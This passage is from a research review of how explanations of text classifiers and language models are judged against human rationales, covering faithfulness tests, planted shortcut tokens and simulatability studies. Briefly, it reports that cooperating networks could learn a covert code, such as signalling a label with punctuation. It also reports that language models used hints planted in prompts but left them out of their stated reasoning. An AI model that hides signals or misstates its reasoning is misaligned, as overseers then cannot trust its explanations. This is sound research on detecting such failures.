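| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The running example is better at ranking a marked word first, and the other attribution is better at finding all the marked words, so neither is better in general. If a whole dataset showed this pattern, researchers should report both results instead of calling one method better overall. They can still use the main measure to answer the question they chose it for, but not to support a broader claim.

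Researchers can also check how easily the top-ranked method changes with the sample. Gomez and Mouchère calculated how many images a benchmark needs to keep the same winner with 95% probability. For four methods that use a network's last layers, an average of 47% of the images was enough with ordinary training, compared with 81% for a mixed group of three methods. If keeping the same winner takes nearly all the texts in a comparison, the top methods are too close to separate.

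Finally, the comparison should include more than one model and dataset if the conclusion is meant to generalize. On the ImageNet mosaics, Fresz and colleagues found that LIME had the best average precision of eight methods for one network and the fifth best for another. Researchers who test a single model can conclude only which method matches people best for that model on the kind of text tested.

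## What a high or low agreement score is evidence of

Even if an attribution beats a demanding baseline and comes close to its ceiling on several measures, its agreement score still depends on two unknowns: which words the model used and how accurately the attribution reflects them.

### Four combinations of model and attribution

*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reads radiology reports and, because of a bias in its training data, predicts cancer from the name of the hospital. A faithful attribution highlights the hospital's name, while a doctor would mark the symptoms, so agreement is low even though the attribution exposes the flaw. An unfaithful attribution that favors medical terms gets a high score and hides the flaw.

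The table uses invented numbers to show how this affects the evidence. Of 100 models, 70 rely on the words people mark and 30 do not. Half the attributions in each group are faithful. Unfaithful attributions match the words people mark 40% of the time in both groups.

| Model relies on | Attribution | Cases | High agreement | Low agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words people mark | Faithful | 35 | 35 | 0 |
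| Words people mark | Unfaithful | 35 | 14 | 21 |
| Other evidence | Faithful | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Other evidence | Unfaithful | 15 | 6 | 9 |

Of the 45 low scores, 21 come from a sound model with an inaccurate explanation, 15 from a flawed model with an accurate explanation, and 9 from a flawed model with an inaccurate explanation. A low score is a sign that something is wrong, but a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether to fix the model or replace the attribution method.

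High scores are more informative about the model than about the attribution. Of the 55 high scores, 49 (89%) involve a sensible model, compared with 70% of all cases. Only 35 (64%) involve a faithful attribution, compared with 50% of all cases.

These figures depend heavily on how often unfaithful attributions match human rationales. If they match 80% of the time, there are 75 high scores, and only 47% of them come from faithful attributions. A high score is then slight evidence against faithfulness, because faithful attributions match human rationales only when the model is sensible, which is 70% of the time. Comparing scores with baselines matched on word class and position reduces this problem.

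### The case against using agreement to judge attributions

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. People need explanations because they don't know how a model reached its predictions, so they can't supply the right answers for such a test. Explanations also have to cover the model's mistakes, and a person's reasons for the correct label are poor evidence of why a model chose the wrong one.

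They also warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge loses the chance to notice that the prediction rests on something irrelevant.

Dai and Goebel argue that when a model bases a diagnosis on the hospital's name, the name is a good rationale, because it lets people see what the model learned and that they shouldn't trust the diagnosis. They measure how accurately a model can classify from a small share of the input, rather than agreement with human rationales. One network selects the words, and a second classifies the text using only those words. On film reviews, their largest model reached 91.2% accuracy from about 10% of the text, compared with 91.4% from all of it.

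In this design, the second network can use only the selected words, but it may not use them the way a reader would. The two networks could learn a code, such as selecting a comma for positive reviews and a full stop for negative ones. Dai and Goebel acknowledge that such systems are vulnerable to this kind of covert signalling.

### The case for using it

Human standards also matter in the hospital example, because a reader has to know that a hospital's name is not evidence of cancer to recognize the highlighted name as a problem. If an attribution is faithful, a researcher can compare it with human rationales to find such cases automatically. The trilingual sentiment study had a similar aim.

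*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that plausible explanations can help annotators, suggest hypotheses or communicate a possible reason, but denies that they identify what produced a decision. It notes that people's explanations have the same problem, since people can give convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly altered. A human rationale may therefore not be a faithful account of the annotator's own decision, let alone the model's.

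Each position needs an assumption that the agreement score itself can't test.

| Position | Necessary assumption |
|---|---|
| Agreement shows which attribution method is most faithful | The model relies on the words people mark |
| Agreement shows whether a model relies on acceptable evidence | The attribution is faithful, and the marks cover the acceptable evidence |
| Agreement shows which highlights will help people | People do better with highlights that resemble their own marks |
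| Agreement is no guide to faithfulness | Models often rely on evidence that people would not mark |

The first two uses can't share one score, because each requires assuming what the other is meant to test. The second use also raises the question of whose evidence counts as acceptable, since groups of annotators can differ in their reasons. The last assumption can hold to varying degrees. Dai and Goebel concede that agreement may be somewhat useful where human knowledge matches the patterns in the data, and they call usability studies with people valuable.

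### Do models rely on the words people mark?

The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung and colleagues) uses two tests of faithfulness that can be applied to any set of words. *Sufficiency* measures whether the words are enough on their own for the model to make its prediction. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the model's confidence drops without them. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applies these tests to human rationales, using the following versions, where P is the probability the model gives to the label it predicted from the full text.

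sufficiency = 1 − max(0, P(full text) − P(marked words only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, P(full text) − P(text without the marked words))

Higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness here. ERASER reports sufficiency as the plain difference between the full-text and rationale-only probabilities, so lower is better there. Suppose the model in the running example gives its label a probability of 0.95 from the full text, 0.80 from the four marked tokens and 0.60 from the other 16. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.85, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

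Neither number means much without a baseline, because a model makes a prediction even when its input contains no words. In one dataset, annotators marked personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They marked nothing in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one", yet this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, because the model classified comments as harmless unless it detected an attack.

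Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the same model's output on an empty text. If the model in the running example gives its label a probability of 0.50 with no input, an empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.55. The normalised sufficiency is (0.85 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67, using the same correction that turns F1 into kappa. The normalised comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.35 divided by the drop of 0.45 from deleting everything, or 0.78.

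Human rationales often did poorly in a test of four kinds of model on six datasets. RoBERTa was the most accurate model, but in five of the six datasets human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the much simpler logistic regression or random forest. Deleting the marked words lowered RoBERTa's confidence by only 0.3 to 0.5 on average. After normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

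All of these models date from 2019 or earlier, but the same reasoning about agreement scores applies to any model. If a model stays confident without the words people marked, it had other evidence. A faithful attribution should give that evidence some weight, which lowers its agreement with the human rationale.

A low score on these tests can have several causes, and only some of them are flaws in the model. In one comment containing two insults, the annotator had missed the second, so deleting the marked words left the model's confidence almost unchanged (comprehensiveness was 0.001). In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other. Those words are enough for a person to recognize the contradiction, but they were not enough for the model, and sufficiency was 0.002.

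The tests can also be flawed, because a model trained on full sentences may behave oddly when given only a few words. When Carton and colleagues trained RoBERTa on rationales alone, its accuracy on rationales improved in four of the six datasets, significantly so on e-SNLI. Some of the rationales' apparent insufficiency therefore came from the model not having been trained on fragments.

### Faithfulness tests can disagree too

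Measuring faithfulness directly, without human rationales, may not settle the dispute, because the result can depend on the test. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common tests, sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of changing the input.

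To see how the reversal happens, suppose the model gives the invented review "Superb and never dull" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and two explanations each select one word.

| Selected word | P from that word alone | P without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| never | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The word "superb" is enough to justify the label, although the model's prediction would barely change without it. "Never" isn't informative by itself, but removing it would make the review describe the film as dull. Both are facts about the model, so we need to know which one the explanation is supposed to convey.

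Shanklin and colleagues argue that people have to justify their choice of faithfulness test by the purpose of the explanation. In the United States, for instance, a lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and both the form of that notice and the law's aims affect which test is suitable. This seems right, so papers should name the test when they call an explanation "faithful", just as they should name the coefficient when they report agreement.

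### Legal experts and court cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, January 2026) reports both kinds of evidence for a classifier trained to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.77 on data with equal numbers of violations and non-violations.

The rationales were extracted with two methods. MaRC, by Brinner and Zarrieß, searches for a mask that selects text so that the model's prediction holds when it is given only that text and fails when that text is removed. ISR tries seven ways of scoring words and, for each case, keeps the selection whose removal changes the prediction most.

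One legal expert marked the facts that supported a violation in ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life. A second expert then read only the extracted text, ten documents from the first expert and ten from each of the two methods, and judged whether each extract supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one.

| | Random words | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|
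| Normalised sufficiency for the model | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness for the model | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Cases that failed both of the expert's criteria | – | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ substantially from those of legal experts, despite strong faithfulness scores. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though the conclusion may still be right. MaRC optimises for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and ISR for something close to comprehensiveness, so each method does well on the test it was designed for. Under a different test, which removes the highest-scoring words and retrains the classifier, the classifier's plain attention weights ranked first, ahead of both methods.

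The expert's main complaint was also about form. Many of the extracts were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on" or "moscow . the first applicant", cut off just before or after the important fact. The first expert had selected whole paragraphs or long passages, averaging 44 tokens compared with 31 for MaRC. A fragment can contain a word the model used and still be useless to a lawyer, so adding the rest of the sentence might change the expert's judgment without changing the model.

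The sample is small because expert time cost thousands of euros, a limitation noted in the study. Seven failures in ten cases are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the difference between seven and nine could easily be due to chance. One expert made all the judgements. The study does show convincingly that these extracts, as they stand, would not help a lawyer. It does not show whether the classifier or the extraction was at fault, which is always uncertain when agreement is low.

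### Planted shortcuts

One way to answer this question is to build a model that relies on known evidence. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* for film reviews and toxic comments on Wikipedia, in four steps.

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, and a rule that links them to the label. In the simplest rule, "#0" means negative and "#1" means positive.
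2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the tokens at random places, and set the label by the rule. Add these copies to the training data, which makes it 20% larger.
3. Check that the model uses the rule. On test texts that all contained the tokens, models trained this way were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing.
4. Count how many of the planted tokens each attribution method ranks at the top.

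Two harder rules required a pair of tokens to appear together or in a certain order. Three datasets and three rules gave nine tests per method. The table gives the lowest and highest precision, with k equal to the number of planted tokens.

| Method | BERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
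| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

No method was best in every case. Gradient × Input found the single planted token every time in the recurrent network, but as rarely as 29% of the time in BERT. The BERT results depended heavily on how researchers reduced a token's many gradient values to one score, as did agreement with e-SNLI highlights in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison.

No annotator would mark "#0" as a reason to dislike a film. With the single-token rule and k set to 1, a perfect attribution would therefore have an agreement with people of exactly zero, and any method that scored higher would be wrong about the model. This suggests a useful check before anyone uses agreement to audit models: compute it for an ordinary model and for one with a planted shortcut. If the score doesn't fall for the second model, the method is not sensitive to what models use. (The coloured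 digits of Bang and colleagues were a test of this kind for images.)

Planted tokens are much simpler than most real evidence, and a method that finds "#0" may still miss evidence spread over a paragraph. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts already in the data. A language model proposes surface patterns that recur in the training texts but shouldn't matter for the label, and writes each one as a rule a program can check. *UNMASK* then edits the texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern. This is more realistic than planting tokens, but it can find only the shortcuts that the language model proposes.

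### Predicting what the model will do

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behavior on new inputs. This differs from testing whether it helps users make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg reject better decisions as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right. Its highlights would improve users' decisions but would not help anyone predict its answer to a new question.

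Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran such a test with 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about the same Wikipedia passage. The language model GPT-5-mini received the passage and another model's answer to one question, then predicted that model's answer to the other, both with and without an explanation of the first answer. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions from adding the explanation, in percentage points.

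| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| The model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Naming the single most influential token did not help (top row), and naming up to three helped only slightly. This should worry anyone who scores attributions token by token, because a token-level attribution could agree well with a human rationale and still be of no use for this purpose.

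The bottom row needs more caution because Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but also improved predictions of the *other* models' answers by 18.2 on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions rather than about Llama. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentions an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which is a good reason to expect any competent model to decline a question about it. The right control is to compare a model's own explanation with one borrowed from another model, as Hong and Roth did. By that standard, only about 6 of the 24 points are specific to Llama.

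The predictor was also a language model, and Hong and Roth leave open how closely its predictions resemble a person's.

### Reasons that language models give for themselves

Language models can also highlight or state their own reasons, which raises the same question. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four open models to classify texts and then pick out the words that justified the answer. They used kappa to compare these words with human rationales for each text the model had classified correctly.

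| Task | Average length in tokens | Kappa with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film reviews | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Signs of forced labour in news articles | 945 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Evidence for or against climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

The climate scores look dismal until one sees that the three annotators agreed with each other at only 0.36.

Brandl and Eberle then masked words and measured how far the model's preference for its answer fell. Masking the words models had picked had at least as much effect as masking the words people had marked. For the first few words, it also had more effect than masking the words that two attribution methods ranked highest. Brandl and Eberle conclude that models can identify faithful rationales.

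But the comparison favors the models. A model's picks have no order, so Brandl and Eberle used the test itself to choose one, masking first whichever picked words lowered the preference most. For the attribution methods, they followed each method's own ranking. When they masked the models' picks in random order, the effect was weaker. The attribution methods also gave much of their weight to the marker at the start of the text, which researchers would normally exclude when comparing attributions with human rationales.

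Other evidence on stated reasons is mixed. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments that planted hints in prompts, much as Bastings and colleagues planted tokens. Models often used the hints to answer but left them out of their written reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, and has no special access to how it reached that answer. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model tested, the model's explanations improved other models' predictions of its behavior, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

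Explanations can agree more with human rationales and yet be less faithful to the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the text so that the decision would change. Larger models' edits changed their decisions more often and targeted more of the words people had marked, so faithfulness and agreement rose together. But when the prompt guided models with rationales, their edits matched human rationales better and changed their decisions less often, so a researcher choosing between the prompts by agreement would have picked the less faithful one.
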